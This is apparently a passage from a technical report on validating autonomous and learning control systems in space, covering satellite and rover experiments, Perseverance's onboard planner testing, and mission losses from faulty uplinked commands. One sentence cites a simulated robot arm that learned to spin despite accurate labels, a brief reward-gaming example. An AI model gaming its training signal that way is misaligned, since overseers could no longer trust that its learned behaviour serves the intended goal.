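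The network coped with faults missing from its simulator, which is better evidence of successful transfer. A wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after being switched on. Wheels also stopped responding near zero speed, and their speed readings sometimes jumped. The network still reached about the same accuracy as in simulation, but the seven turns took an average of 66 seconds to settle, compared with 34 seconds when the team simulated them. A safety calculation that used the simulated times would have been wrong by about a factor of two. Such an error could cause Limpet to fall into a trench instead of stopping before it.

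The satellite also measured its accuracy with the same gyroscopes that the network used for steering. If they had drifted, the satellite could have pointed the wrong way while reporting almost no error. A separate monitor would have switched the network off if it had exceeded the safety limits, but it never did, so the flight did not test the shutdown. If the 13 turns count as independent decisions, success in all of them is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 21 per cent.

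### Flying a robot inside the space station

The other flight, on 27 May 2025, used Astrobee, a cube-shaped NASA robot that moves around inside the International Space Station using electric fans. It measures about 30 centimetres on each side. A team from the US Naval Research Laboratory replaced its usual controller with a learned policy, which also stayed fixed during the flight.

*Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained the policy on a simulated robot through 22 levels of increasing difficulty. At the easiest level, the robot always moved to the same point half a metre away. Later levels varied the target, the direction the robot had to face and its mass. The team varied the mass because they did not know whether the real robot would be carrying an arm. In simulated tests,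 the policy reached its target 92 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for a policy trained without levels.

The team then tested the policy on a granite table, where a copy of the robot floated on a cushion of air. The policy worked both with and without the arm. However, the robot could only slide and turn on the flat surface, so half of the movements possible in orbit were untested before the flight.

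The flight in the APIARY experiment lasted about seven minutes and included eight manoeuvres (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025). The robot undocked, turned each way, moved half a metre and returned to its dock, where its first attempt to redock failed. When the position error exceeded a set limit, the software switched to the usual controller, which held the robot still. A human operator then started another attempt, and the robot docked even though the signal was lost.

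Unlike the InnoCube flight, this one tested the fallback, and it worked. Chapin and colleagues could not determine why the docking failed, but they suspect the robot misjudged its position. If so, the fault may have been outside the learned policy, and training the policy further might not have prevented it.

The learned policy was also less accurate than the usual controller. When undocking, it stopped short of its half-metre target, though within the permitted error of 10 centimetres. One failure in eight manoeuvres is consistent with the simulated success rate of 92 per cent, but eight manoeuvres are too few to confirm it. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in eight independent attempts is 49 per cent (1 − 0.92^8).

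### Learning in orbit

Several satellites have changed their own models in orbit, but these models learned to recognise conditions or objects, not to choose actions. In OPS-SAT's OrbitAI experiment, the satellite trained models in flight to detect when sunlight might damage its camera lens. *OPS-SAT Spacecraft Autonomy with TensorFlow Lite, Unsupervised Learning, and Online Machine Learning* (Labrèche, Evans and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best model reached 89 per cent balanced accuracy, a measure that gives rare and common cases equal weight. ESA also credits OPS-SAT with the first retraining of an onboard AI model with live flight data.

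In autumn 2022, an Oxford-led team sent software to another satellite, ION SCV004. The software trained a simple model on board to detect changes in cloud cover, according to Oxford Sparks' *Researchers successfully train a machine learning model in outer space*.

A satellite can also learn from people on the ground. The small satellite SpIRIT keeps its images on board. The ground team sends it only approved labels, which it uses to make limited changes to its cloud detector. Joukhadar (2026), in *Flight Demonstration of On Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT*, compared the detector before and after an update on the same images. Its ROC AUC, a measure of how reliably it ranks cloudy cases above clear ones, rose by 0.510. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1, so the old detector scored at most 0.49 on those images, no better than guessing. Improving such a detector is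 easier than improving one that already works.

This arrangement requires approval of the labels but not of the trained model. Accurate labels can still lead to a bad result, as they did with the simulated robot arm that learned to spin. Limpet's operators would therefore also need a check like SpIRIT's after each lesson.

### Steering with a model trained in orbit

In *Learning in Orbit*, Lupu, Grauer and colleagues (2026) steered a satellite with a model trained in orbit. People on the ground marked the Moon in 40 images from the satellite's thermal camera and sent up the labels. On 8 August 2025, the satellite trained a neural network on these labels for about 13 minutes. The researchers scored the network by dividing the area that it and the labels both marked by the area that either marked. The network's average score was above 0.9 out of 1.

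These labels are operator feedback, and they changed a component that later controlled where the satellite pointed. The satellite calculated the new weights itself, but the operators started each training session and first tried to steer with the result on 25 November. They had more than three months to examine the model before then, far longer than they would have with a vehicle that retrains overnight and drives in the morning.

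To track the Moon, the satellite found it in each image, estimated its position and turned to centre it. The software crashed in the first attempt. In the next four, the pointing command averaged between 168 and 580 pixels from the centre of the 640-pixel-wide image over the first three minutes. In the last two, on 26 and 30 January 2026, the averages were 7 and 14 pixels.

Most of the trouble came from ordinary software. It mistakenly doubled every correction, so when the Moon was 10 pixels off centre, the satellite turned by the equivalent of 20 pixels. The camera software also kept a queue of four images, so the satellite was reacting to old pictures. The team shortened the queue, processed images more often and reduced the size of each correction. Three of the poor runs came after the satellite retrained its network on 15 December, so retraining alone had not solved the problem. Operators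 who saw only that the satellite had missed the Moon might have sent more labels without fixing the software.

Neither this experiment nor SpIRIT's involved a policy that kept learning from the results of its own actions. Lu and colleagues describe continual updates to a policy's weights as a separate research direction. They want researchers to check that each update preserves abilities engineers have already validated, and to provide a way to reverse the update.

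### A ground robot that learns as it walks

A robot on Earth has come closer to this kind of learning. In *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*, Cai, Mao and Lebiere (2026) tested a four-legged robot that used only its onboard computer to learn to move through a forest. Its reward was based on its own sensor readings, with no human feedback, and increased when it stayed stable, kept away from obstacles and approached its goal.

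The design, called CogRun, is a form of runtime assurance. A backup that does not learn takes over if the robot comes within 1.2 metres of an obstacle or its body rises or drops too far. The learning part stores what the backup did and trains on it. It also loses reward whenever the backup takes over, which discourages it from relying on the backup to correct dangerous choices.

Cai and colleagues compared CogRun with three earlier designs that also combine learning with a safety backup. Each made 20 consecutive trips along a stony forest path, learning as it went.

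| Design | Trips with a loss of balance | Trips with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| CogRun | 0 | 0 |
| Real-DRL | 7 | 2 |
| Model Predictive Shielding | 6 | 4 |
| Runtime Learning Machine | 6 | 3 |

The earlier designs' results show that a backup alone does not make learning safe. CogRun completed 19 of the 20 trips. On the remaining trip, the robot entered what Cai and colleagues call a dead zone, a place it could reach but not cross safely. The limits on obstacle distance and body height did not cover this hazard. Somebody can carry a robot out of a forest, but nobody could do that for Limpet.

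The 20 trips are also a small sample. Even if they were independent, zero collisions would be consistent with an average collision rate of up to 14 per cent, and the policy was changing throughout. In another test, the robot learned for five trips in one environment and continued learning in two others. Cai and colleagues report that it stayed safe, but do not report returning it to the first environment to check whether it had forgotten anything.

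### Reusing large general models

Engineers can reduce the learning needed in space by starting with a *foundation model*, which is trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. Lupu and colleagues used one indirectly. Before launch, they trained their small network to imitate a large vision model on about 14 million general images, which is partly why 40 pictures of the Moon were enough for the learning done in orbit.

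Reusing a model that controls movement is harder. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics*, conclude that researchers have not sufficiently tested whether the benefits seen on Earth transfer to motion in space and to limited onboard computers. When a robot arm on a free-floating spacecraft moves, it also turns the spacecraft, so the same command moves the hand to a different place than it would if the arm were bolted to a factory floor. Wang and colleagues say that changes to a model's weights need their own evaluation, with regression tests before release.

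Physical tests on Earth can mislead engineers too. Wang and colleagues describe experiments on aircraft flying arcs that briefly reduce gravity. Wheels gripped the soil less and sank further than in ground tests under the same load, because gravity also affects how the soil behaves. A rover made lighter for tests on Earth is therefore an imperfect stand-in for one on the Moon. A tank of mud on shore could also be a poor model of the deep seabed.

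### From minutes to years

A short test on real hardware can reveal many transfer problems, because a delayed wheel or a doubled correction has an effect within minutes. Slower processes need longer tests. InnoCube's wheels gradually build up momentum as outside forces push on the satellite, and the team had trained a second network to remove that momentum using magnets. This takes more than 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes), but the project limited each experiment to 15 minutes for safety and power reasons, so the team left the second network out and plans to test it later. Such short experiments could also reveal almost nothing about how the policy would cope with years of wear.

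A system can also have less operating experience than its time in orbit suggests. Lupu and colleagues report results from about a year of operations, but the drive that stored the satellite's data was switched on for only about 45 hours. Checks after six and twelve months found no corrupted files. The team used radiation tests on the ground to estimate a 10 per cent chance that such a drive would fail permanently within two years. A mission that relies on stored copies of old policies for rollback would have to plan for that possibility.

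Operators could learn more about slow change by repeating a short test throughout the mission. InnoCube can store several networks and load any of them on command. If its operators repeated the same seven turns every year with the original network and performance declined, they could look for the cause in the hardware or the surroundings, because the policy would not have changed. Running the newest network on the same day would help them separate the effect of retraining from that of ageing.

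Limpet could do something similar by driving a short, flat course twice a year, once with its original policy and once with the current one. Ten pairs of drives would reveal only large changes and provide little evidence about how it drives on steep or soft ground. The comparison would also be impossible if Limpet overwrote its original policy to make room for what it learned.

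## Autonomy in use on Mars: testing campaigns and operating records

NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, has run autonomous software there for years, while the satellites and the space station robot ran theirs for minutes at a time. A program called the On Board Planner has controlled the rover's daily schedule since 5 October 2023, according to *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026).

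The planner is a scheduler that runs a frozen policy and does not learn. Engineers change the policy only by sending new software or settings from Earth. The planner's record is therefore not evidence that a learning system would be safe on Mars, but it shows how much work engineers put into checking autonomy on a distant machine even when the policy stays the same. No rover that learns its policy on Mars has a comparable record, because current planetary autonomy is "largely model-based and preconfigured", according to *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026).

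### How the planner works

Before Perseverance had the planner, operators sent it a fixed timetable. Each activity had a set start time and a generous time allowance, so the rover often finished early and then sat idle. This wasted energy, because the rover uses more power when awake than it generates. In *In OBP We Trust* (2024), Parjan and Gaines cite a study of an earlier rover, Curiosity, whose activities took on average 28 per cent less time than allowed. *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024) reports that nearly half the Martian days in Perseverance's first three science campaigns did not advance the campaign.

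Operators now send a list of activities with priorities, permitted times, battery limits and rules about which activity must follow which. The planner then works like this:

1. It takes the activity with the highest priority and finds a time that meets all the rules.
2. It fixes the activity there and goes on to the next one, without ever going back to move an earlier choice.
3. While the rover works, a second program checks once a second whether the next activity can start early or has to wait.
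4. If an activity fails, or ends much earlier or later than expected, the planner builds a new schedule. It also does this when the rover wakes, and at regular intervals.

A planner that never revisits its earlier choices can produce a poor schedule. Suppose the rover is awake from 10:00 to 14:00. Its first priority is a two-hour drive that can start at any time, and its second is a one-hour observation that has to start at 11:00. If the planner schedules the drive for 10:00, the observation no longer fits, although a drive at 12:00 would have left room for both.

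Engineers accepted this weakness because the rover's processor runs at only 133 megahertz and must also run other critical tasks. The simple design also made the planner easier to check. Reich and Chien (2025) explain in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* that the team could prove that the scheduler always finishes, because every part of it does a limited amount of work. To get that guarantee, the team replaced one open-ended heating calculation with a lookup table. They also dropped a refinement that predicted how long each scheduling run would take, because the gain did not justify the extra code and testing. Limpet's designers would have to make the same judgement about a learned component, but they would also have to repeat part of the testing after every update.

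### From requirements to tests

Development began in 2016, and the testing campaign began in October 2021, two years before the planner took control. Parjan and Gaines describe 154 requirements covered by 32 *verification activities* (groups of related test cases). A table linked each requirement to the activities that provided evidence for it. The team reviewed every proposed test, tried it in a quick simulator, ran it formally and then presented the results for approval. Reich and Chien later reported 35 activities and 182 test cases but only 139 requirements and guidance items, so they probably counted requirements differently.

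The main difficulty in testing was the number of ways a rover's day can unfold. On Mars the planner has run between 5 and 55 times a day, averaging about 16. If each run had only two possible outcomes, 16 runs would allow 65,536 (2^16) different days. Teams testing earlier autonomous satellites mostly ran whole scenarios under varied conditions. Reich and Chien judged that this would not be enough for a rover, whose surroundings and activities are less predictable. They first tested individual capabilities, such as heating, waking up and responding to faults, then used whole-day scenarios as a second check.

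The team used four test systems:

| Test system | What is real | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Plansim | The planner only | Drafting tests quickly |
| Workstation Testset | All the flight software | Most of the formal tests |
| Mission System Testbed | Flight software and flight computer | Tests of speed and heating |
| Vehicle System Testbed | A nearly identical rover on Earth | Whole-system tests with driving and imaging |

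According to Parjan and Gaines, the Workstation Testset runs at six times real time. At that speed, running all 182 test cases once on one copy would take about a month if each covered a single Martian day. Many covered several days, so the team automated the tests and ran copies of the testset in parallel. An operator team repeating such a campaign for every gated update would need the same automation. The planner's team had not fully automated its regression tests. For each new release of the flight software, it reran a large share of the old procedures and looked for differences, and it still hoped to find a smaller set that could run automatically.

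Because the planner arrived late in the mission, its testers had about 500 Martian days of real operations to draw on. They converted plans that the rover had already carried out into the planner's format and ran them again in simulation. With plans from a fast drive on days 385 to 410, they could compare distance and energy under the old and new methods. Reich and Chien say that this real data replaced a formal campaign of randomly varied tests, which would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing. Such a campaign would be critical for Limpet's engineers before departure, when they would have no operating data. Once Limpet had spent a year on the seabed, they would have 52 weeks of real operations to replay whenever they tested an update.

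The campaign found and resolved 57 anomalies. Some led to a software fix, after which an engineer reran the test that had revealed the problem. Others led to a workaround, such as a new rule for operators. Several critical anomalies concerned heating, which is hard to test because motors and instruments have to warm up before use, warming takes longer in the cold morning, and control of the heaters passes between two computers when the rover goes to sleep.

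### A case study: what should happen after a failure

One verification activity in Parjan and Gaines's paper tested the rules that make one rover activity wait for another. Operators need these rules because the planner can reschedule activities, and a picture meant to show the ground after a drive is useless if the rover takes it before the drive.

The rules can be strict or lenient. Under the strict rule, activity D can start only if activity C has finished. Under the lenient one, D can also start if C never got a place in the schedule. The testers created chains of four activities, A to D, caused different faults, and compared the two rules. They expected these results:

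| Fault | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| C runs too long and the software stops it | D runs | D runs |
| B runs too long and leaves no time for C | D does not run | D runs |
| The commands for C never reached the rover | D does not run | D runs |

In the first row, D runs even under the strict rule because "finished" includes activities that failed or that the software stopped. If D depends on C's success, operators have to use another rule that requires it.

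Parjan and Gaines then describe a test modelled on how the rover's drivers set up a drive. Activity C required A to succeed and B to finish. Activities D and E followed under the lenient rule. When the tester forced A to fail, the planner removed C from the schedule but still ran D and E in the right order, as expected.

In another, less obvious test, activity B could run if A succeeded or if an activity called X had not been scheduled. X did not exist in the plan, so a person might expect the second condition to be true, but the specification requires the planner to treat any condition about an unknown activity as false. If an operator mistypes a name, the planner leaves the activity out, which is safer than running it at the wrong time. But the operator could lose an observation without understanding why. This behaviour passes verification, but whether it serves the mission depends on operators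 knowing about it.

In a second case study from the same paper, validation changed the specification. The team had postponed a feature that lets the planner draw from a longer list of activities. It then found in whole-system tests that multi-day plans needed more activities than expected, so it moved the feature into the first release and tested it.

### From a twin rover to Mars

Most of these tests used simulated hardware, so the team still had to check that the results applied to a real rover. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, describes how they did this in stages. In July and November 2022, the planner ran on the twin rover on Earth, including a first drive. Between May and July 2023, it made three trials on Mars:

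- In the first, it controlled the rover for about 30 minutes, using dummy activities that moved nothing.
- In the second, it also handled communications, sleep, waking and heating, still with dummy activities.
- In the third, it ran a whole Martian day of real science and engineering work.

All three succeeded, but they were careful demonstrations with plans that the team had written well in advance. To test ordinary working conditions, the operators held a full rehearsal with the twin rover in August 2023. They planned one day, ran it on the twin, and used the resulting data to plan the next. They only partly met the objective concerning heating that continues during the handover from one plan to another, but fully met all the others.

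More than 150 staff also attended training in July 2023, which consisted of seven sessions and over ten hours of material. For about the first six months of operation, a specialist in the planner's behaviour joined each planning shift. Scientists worried that the software might interfere with their observations, so the team assured them that it could move an activity only within the times they allowed and could not change the activity's content.

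Engineers also released the planner in stages. The first version could shorten, lengthen or shift activities but had to keep them in order. The second could reorder them, start drives early and add optional activities if the rover had time and energy to spare. Engineers permanently left some features they had already written switched off, because the benefit did not justify the work of testing and preparing for them. For Limpet, a similar first stage might let a new policy adjust speed and timing while the old policy still chose the route.

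### Updating the rover with an incomplete twin

A 2025 update to the rover's driving software, which is separate from the planner, shows how a gated update can go wrong before it is sent to Mars. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers designed Perseverance to drive 20 kilometres, but the mission team now wants it to last for up to 100, so engineers had to test its wheel motors for longer. They took some of the motors for these tests from the twin, so it could not drive when regression tests for the new software began in November 2024.

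It returned in March 2025 with motors on only four of its six wheels. Delaying the approval meeting by six weeks still didn't leave enough time to finish the tests. The project then split the update in two. Engineers completed regression tests for the changes they could not switch off, and sent the other new features to Mars disabled. Perseverance began using the new driving software in August 2025, and engineers approved some of the disabled features months later, when the tests were complete.

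This solution works only if engineers can separate the changes. A new driving feature may have its own switch, but retraining a neural network changes many weights at once, so engineers cannot disable only the untested part of what it learned. Limpet's designers could get some of the same flexibility by keeping each lesson as a separate correction to a fixed policy. They should also budget for spare parts, so that wear tests do not ruin the twin they need for regression tests.

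### The operating record

The planner's team has published these totals:

| Up to | Plans | Martian days | Scheduling runs | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | 257 | 429 | 6,917 | 13 km |
| 25 September 2025 | 384 | 656 | 10,688 | 17.4 km |
| December 2025 | Over 400 | Over 700 | Not given | Over 20 km |

The first row comes from Waldram, the second from *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025), and the third from a later talk of the same name (Chien, 2026). Up to September 2025, no anomaly had forced the operators to return to the old method. They had returned to it temporarily, as planned, when the Sun came between Earth and Mars and during a software update.

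By March 2025, operators had filed 25 anomaly reports related to the new way of working, out of 159 for the whole mission. Waldram traces three and a half of them to heating, one and a half to the planner's flight software and one to a process on the ground; the halves apparently come from one report with two causes. In one case, activating a plan in an unusual way exposed a flaw that made the rover reject the plan. Testing had already revealed critical anomalies caused by heating.

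Parjan and Gaines report that, under the planner's first release, the rover could not use about 20 per cent of the energy saved because of limits on the battery's charge. The second release addressed this with optional activities, which use spare energy on the same day. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, Chien found that 96 per cent of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7 per cent to the activities that operators had directly requested.

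In October 2026, Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reported that the planner had raised the Perseverance rover's science productivity by more than 10 per cent. On 11 October, the rover broke the record for the greatest distance driven on another world, according to NASA (2026).

### What the record cannot separate

This is an observational record of one rover. The days that used the planner were not randomly assigned, so comparing the rover's work before and after October 2023 cannot isolate the planner's effect.

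The planner's own contribution could be larger or smaller than 10 per cent, because other changes over the same years would also have raised or lowered productivity. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) describes two months in 2024 when the ground was too complex for the rover's autonomous driving software. The rover's drives then averaged 43 metres, compared with 130 metres for drives that used the software. The planner was in control throughout. Engineers also improved the driving software and found a way to grind rock surfaces in fewer days. The robotics team lost 25 members between September 2024 and December 2025, and wildfires near JPL stopped operations for 12 days.

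Safety is even harder to attribute, because careful operators write every plan and simulate it before sending it. Waldram says operators caught far more planner-related problems on the ground than on the rover. They have also learned to avoid plans that break easily. For example, an imaging session that runs long could delay a drive past its latest permitted start. The old timetable covered this risk with generous time allowances. Chien recommends that operators using the planner set a cut-off time for the imaging instead. A mediocre planner could therefore have as clean a record as an excellent one if its operators were better, and the rover's other safety software could prevent harm with either planner.

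"No forced return to the old method" is also a narrow measure of success. Operators decide whether to return, and they may prefer to work around a fault. The measure also leaves out safe schedules that missed a valuable observation, as in the example of the drive at 10:00. Finally, 656 days without a forced return are consistent with a forced-return rate of up to about 0.5 per cent a day, and that bound depends on treating the first and second releases as the same system.

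Alternating the two methods at random on Mars would have been a fairer test, but operators would have had to stay trained in both. Waldram says the team wanted to avoid this because it could cause confusion and command errors. Running the same plan under both methods in simulation, as the testers did with the fast drive, avoids that risk, but the results depend on how well the simulator reproduces Mars.

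Individual decisions are easier to examine. After each scheduling run, the rover saves a summary of the schedule and the conditions at the start and end. Because the scheduling code on Earth is identical to the rover's, engineers can run it from those starting conditions and trace every step. This largely solves the reconstruction problem that Castano and colleagues described for a mission to Neptune.

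### Changing a policy by changing its criteria

AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science), another program on Perseverance, picks targets for the rover's instruments, and scientists can change its choices without training it. According to the *Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report* (2025), AEGIS finds candidate targets in a camera image, ranks them by criteria such as size, shape and brightness, and takes detailed measurements of the best ones. It can do this before anyone on Earth has seen the image. *Adaptive sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance rover* (2024) traces the idea to the Opportunity rover, which detected rocks during long drives and took further pictures of them. Curiosity later used a version to point one of its instruments.

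Scientists set the criteria and can revise them when they see what the rover has chosen. Such a revision counts as operator feedback, although no algorithm learns from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each rock's score is a weighted sum of its brightness and size, like the route scores in coactive learning. The table gives the brightness weight first:

| Rock | Brightness | Size | Score with weights 2 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 2 |
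|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and pale | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Large and dark | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The rover measures the pale rock with the first pair of weights. If the scientists decide they have enough pale rocks, they can swap the weights so that the rover measures the dark one.

In coactive learning, an algorithm would estimate the same two weights from the scientists' edits. Setting the weights by hand makes them easier to check, because everybody knows what changed and why, and a newcomer can read the current criteria instead of guessing at them from years of old rankings. The scientists still need a regression test, but they can easily rerun the ranking on images already on Earth.

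The drawback is that scientists have to know what they want and express it in terms the software can measure. A geologist may recognise a promising rock without being able to say how bright or round it should be. Jamieson and colleagues' underwater reward model suits that situation because it needs only labels. A mission could start with explicit criteria and add a learned model only for preferences the criteria miss, leaving engineers less to check after each lesson.

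### Drives planned by a learned model on Earth

In demonstrations on 8 and 10 December 2025, JPL used generative AI to help plan the rover's routes (NASA 2026, reprinted by Tech Briefs). The learned model, Anthropic's Claude, ran on Earth and created the waypoints that mark out a drive, a task human planners normally do by hand.

R&D World reports that JPL's engineers gave Claude images and elevation data from orbit, and that Claude wrote the waypoints in the command language the rover's human drivers use. According to Payload, Claude built the route in 10-metre segments and revised it several times. Engineers then tested the route on a simulated copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's expected positions and possible hazards. They made minor changes based on images Claude had not seen, then sent the commands to Mars.

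Perseverance drove 456 metres over the two days, according to Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days*. It drove 246 of those metres on 10 December. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence just drove NASA's robotic rover on Mars* says the route was created without human input, but engineers did change it. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says the route was otherwise sound and engineers estimate the method will halve planning time. Two drives are too few to show how often the model would propose a dangerous route.

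Wang and colleagues contrast this arrangement with AEGIS, which makes its choices on board. The arrangement also differs from a gated update because the engineers approved each route instead of the model. They did not have to prove anything about a very large neural network, and the same check would still apply if JPL switched to a newer version of Claude. The rover's own software remained fixed between updates. But people have to repeat the check for every drive, and a simulation can miss any hazard that is absent from its terrain data. This limit matters because the engineers' changes relied on pictures that the model had not used.

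Limpet's operators choose a route only once a week, so they would have plenty of time for such a check but much less data to check the route against. Perseverance's planners had detailed images from orbit and from the rover itself, whereas Limpet sends home a few kilobytes and one small picture. Limpet's operators would need enough sonar data to simulate the ground ahead before they could use a route planner on shore. If the link could not carry that much data, the route choice would have to stay on board.

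## Faults that appeared after launch

Perseverance's operators have caught most planner-related problems before sending a plan to Mars. On three earlier missions, a faulty command reached the spacecraft and contact ended for good. Those spacecraft did not learn but ran fixed software that engineers changed from the ground, so their losses show that operators can end a mission through the same channel they use to send corrections.

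### Mars Global Surveyor: a correction at the wrong address

NASA's Mars Global Surveyor had operated for ten years when it fell silent in November 2006. Its two redundant control systems should have held identical settings. One setting determined where the main antenna would point in contingency mode, the spacecraft's safe mode. The review board's preliminary report, NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), traces the loss:

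1. In September 2005, operators updated the antenna setting on the two systems at different times and entered it with slightly different precision. The difference was too small to matter.
2. A later readout of the full memory revealed the mismatch, and the operators decided to correct it.
3. In June 2006, they sent the correction to the wrong memory addresses. It disabled the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted the antenna setting for contingency mode.
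4. On 2 November 2006, a command to turn the panels away from the Sun drove one of them against its mechanical stop. The fault-protection software treated this as a stuck joint and switched to contingency mode.
5. In that mode, the spacecraft turned one of its batteries towards the Sun. The power software misread the heat as overcharging and cut the charging short, and the other battery could not power the spacecraft alone.
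6. The corrupted setting pointed the antenna away from Earth, so operators could neither see the problem nor correct it. Both batteries probably ran flat within 12 hours.

The June mistake did no visible harm for five months because nothing had yet used the damaged settings. A regression test of normal operations during that time would probably have passed. Limpet's operators should therefore test its fallback after every update, even those unrelated to it.

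The first warning was also misleading. During a 13-minute contact on 2 November, the spacecraft reported a stuck panel drive and a successful switch to the backup, and showed no sign of immediate danger. Two hours later, the main receivers could not detect its signal. Other ground equipment had recorded a weaker signal in the hours after the fault, but the team did not find the recording until the following week.

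NASA's board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that the procedures were inadequate to catch the errors. NASA had extended the mission four times while cutting budgets and staff. The board found no direct evidence that the cuts caused the loss, but judged that such cuts can increase risk. It also said the project should have checked periodically whether the settings still suited the spacecraft's condition.

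### Viking 1: new battery instructions over old antenna data

The Viking 1 lander had been on Mars for more than six years when its operators lost it in a similar way. One of its two receivers had failed, and the other was permanently connected to the main antenna. *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) explains that all communication therefore depended on a stored program that kept this antenna pointed at Earth.

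By January 1982, three of the lander's four batteries were losing capacity. Specialists reviewed the problem in August and recommended discharging the batteries to a known voltage instead of for a fixed time. In November, a ground station sent new charging instructions that overwrote the antenna-pointing data, and operators did not receive the next transmission they expected.

The mission had few staff by then, and stations sent its commands by hand. A station received each command list by teletype and loaded it. A team on the network then read the list back and checked the bit pattern. That check could catch a copying error, but not a wrong address that everyone had copied correctly.

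The engineers first suspected that low battery voltage had tripped a switch. When they realised what the new instructions had overwritten, they used an old simulation program to calculate where the antenna would point if the lander read the battery values as angles. The antenna would point at Earth only by chance, on particular days. They transmitted at high power, hoping the lander would pick up commands from the side of its antenna.

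The old manual method made this harder. A station could send at most 24 commands at once and needed two minutes to load and verify each one, or 48 minutes for a full batch. The engineers wanted to send at least 30 commands every 20 minutes, so they had new software written and first used it on 1 February 1983. The project gave up in March. The lander never responded, so the overwritten antenna data remains the likely but unconfirmed explanation.

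In January 1982, engineers had given the lander a backup by programming it to transmit automatically after about two months without a command. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced that engineers would listen for this signal on 5 May. But the designers had intended the backup for a failed receiver, and the signal still had to go out through the same antenna. Limpet would have the same weakness if its emergency beacon relied on settings that an ordinary update could overwrite.

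### Phobos 1: one wrong character

Controllers sent new software to the Soviet probe Phobos 1 on 29 August 1988, while it was on its way to Mars. According to The Space Review, a one-character error switched off the system that controlled the probe's orientation, something engineers would do only in ground tests, and the flight software had no safeguard against this. jatan.space's *A brief history of space missions lost to human errors* adds that the software still contained test code that engineers should have removed.

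The probe turned its solar panels away from the Sun and drained its batteries. Controllers discovered the problem when the probe missed a scheduled contact on 2 September, according to UFRGS's *Phobos 1 and 2 to Mars*. These are brief secondary accounts that do not explain how the error got past review, so they support fewer lessons than NASA's report on Surveyor.

Operator feedback is just as vulnerable to small errors. Limpet's operators might encode "ridge above mud" as a single bit. If somebody entered the wrong bit, the message would still have a valid format, and training would lower the score of ridges instead of raising it. Limpet could guard against this by repeating each ranking back to the operators and waiting for confirmation before training. With a weekly link, this would delay training on each ranking by at least a week.

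### Remote Agent: a deadlock in flight

A fault can also be in the software from the start and appear only in flight. Remote Agent, an AI program that did not learn, planned and carried out activities on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe and diagnosed faults. It took control on 17 May 1999, and about 20 hours later it failed to switch off the probe's ion engine as planned. The component that issued commands had stopped, although the probe was healthy. Operators collected diagnostic data and halted the experiment that afternoon.

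The component had stopped because two of its tasks were waiting for each other. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe how this happened. Each task slept until the other signalled an event. To avoid sleeping through a signal, a task first checked a counter that went up with every event. With invented counter values, the fatal sequence was:

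| Step | Task A | Task B | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the counter still at 7 and decides to sleep | Still working | 7 |
| 2 | Has not yet fallen asleep | Signals an event | 8 |
| 3 | Falls asleep until the next signal from B | Waits for a signal from A | 8 |

The signal in step 2 had no effect because task A was not yet asleep, and A did not check the counter again. After step 3, neither task could wake the other. Programmers can prevent this by making the check and the start of sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt.

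The fault depended on exactly when the processor switched between tasks, which the testers did not control. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) reports that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the fault. If those runs had represented flight conditions, they would have put an upper limit of about 0.1 per cent per run on the failure rate, yet the program failed on its first run in space. This could have been bad luck, but Havelund and colleagues point out that task switching is highly sensitive to its surroundings, such as what else the computer is running, so the ground tests may have been a poor guide to the timing in flight.

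Two years earlier, the same research group had used model checking on another part of this component and found five errors, one of which had exactly the same pattern as the later deadlock. The researchers needed about 12 person-weeks to turn roughly 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model, but each automated search then took 20 seconds or less. They did not analyse the rest of the component because they were evaluating the method and had no resources for a full analysis. In any case, programmers wrote the faulty code after the analysis had ended.

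After the failure, the group tried to find the fault without learning its location from the flight team. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines on Friday and Saturday, and others had found the deadlock by Sunday morning. The exercise shows that model checking can quickly confirm a suspicion. It is weaker evidence that the group would have found the fault before flight, because its members knew roughly which programs had stopped communicating and recognised the pattern from 1997.

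### Why the team did not send the fix

The flight team found the cause within a day and wrote a correction. Overnight, it also designed a six-hour experiment to cover the remaining 30 per cent of its objectives, and tested both together. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the project accepted the new experiment but refused the correction because it had not been tested enough. The project judged the deadlock very unlikely to recur in six hours, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did.

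The second run, on 21 May, met all the remaining objectives despite another fault. A message about the engine got lost, so Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state became wrong, but the error was harmless.

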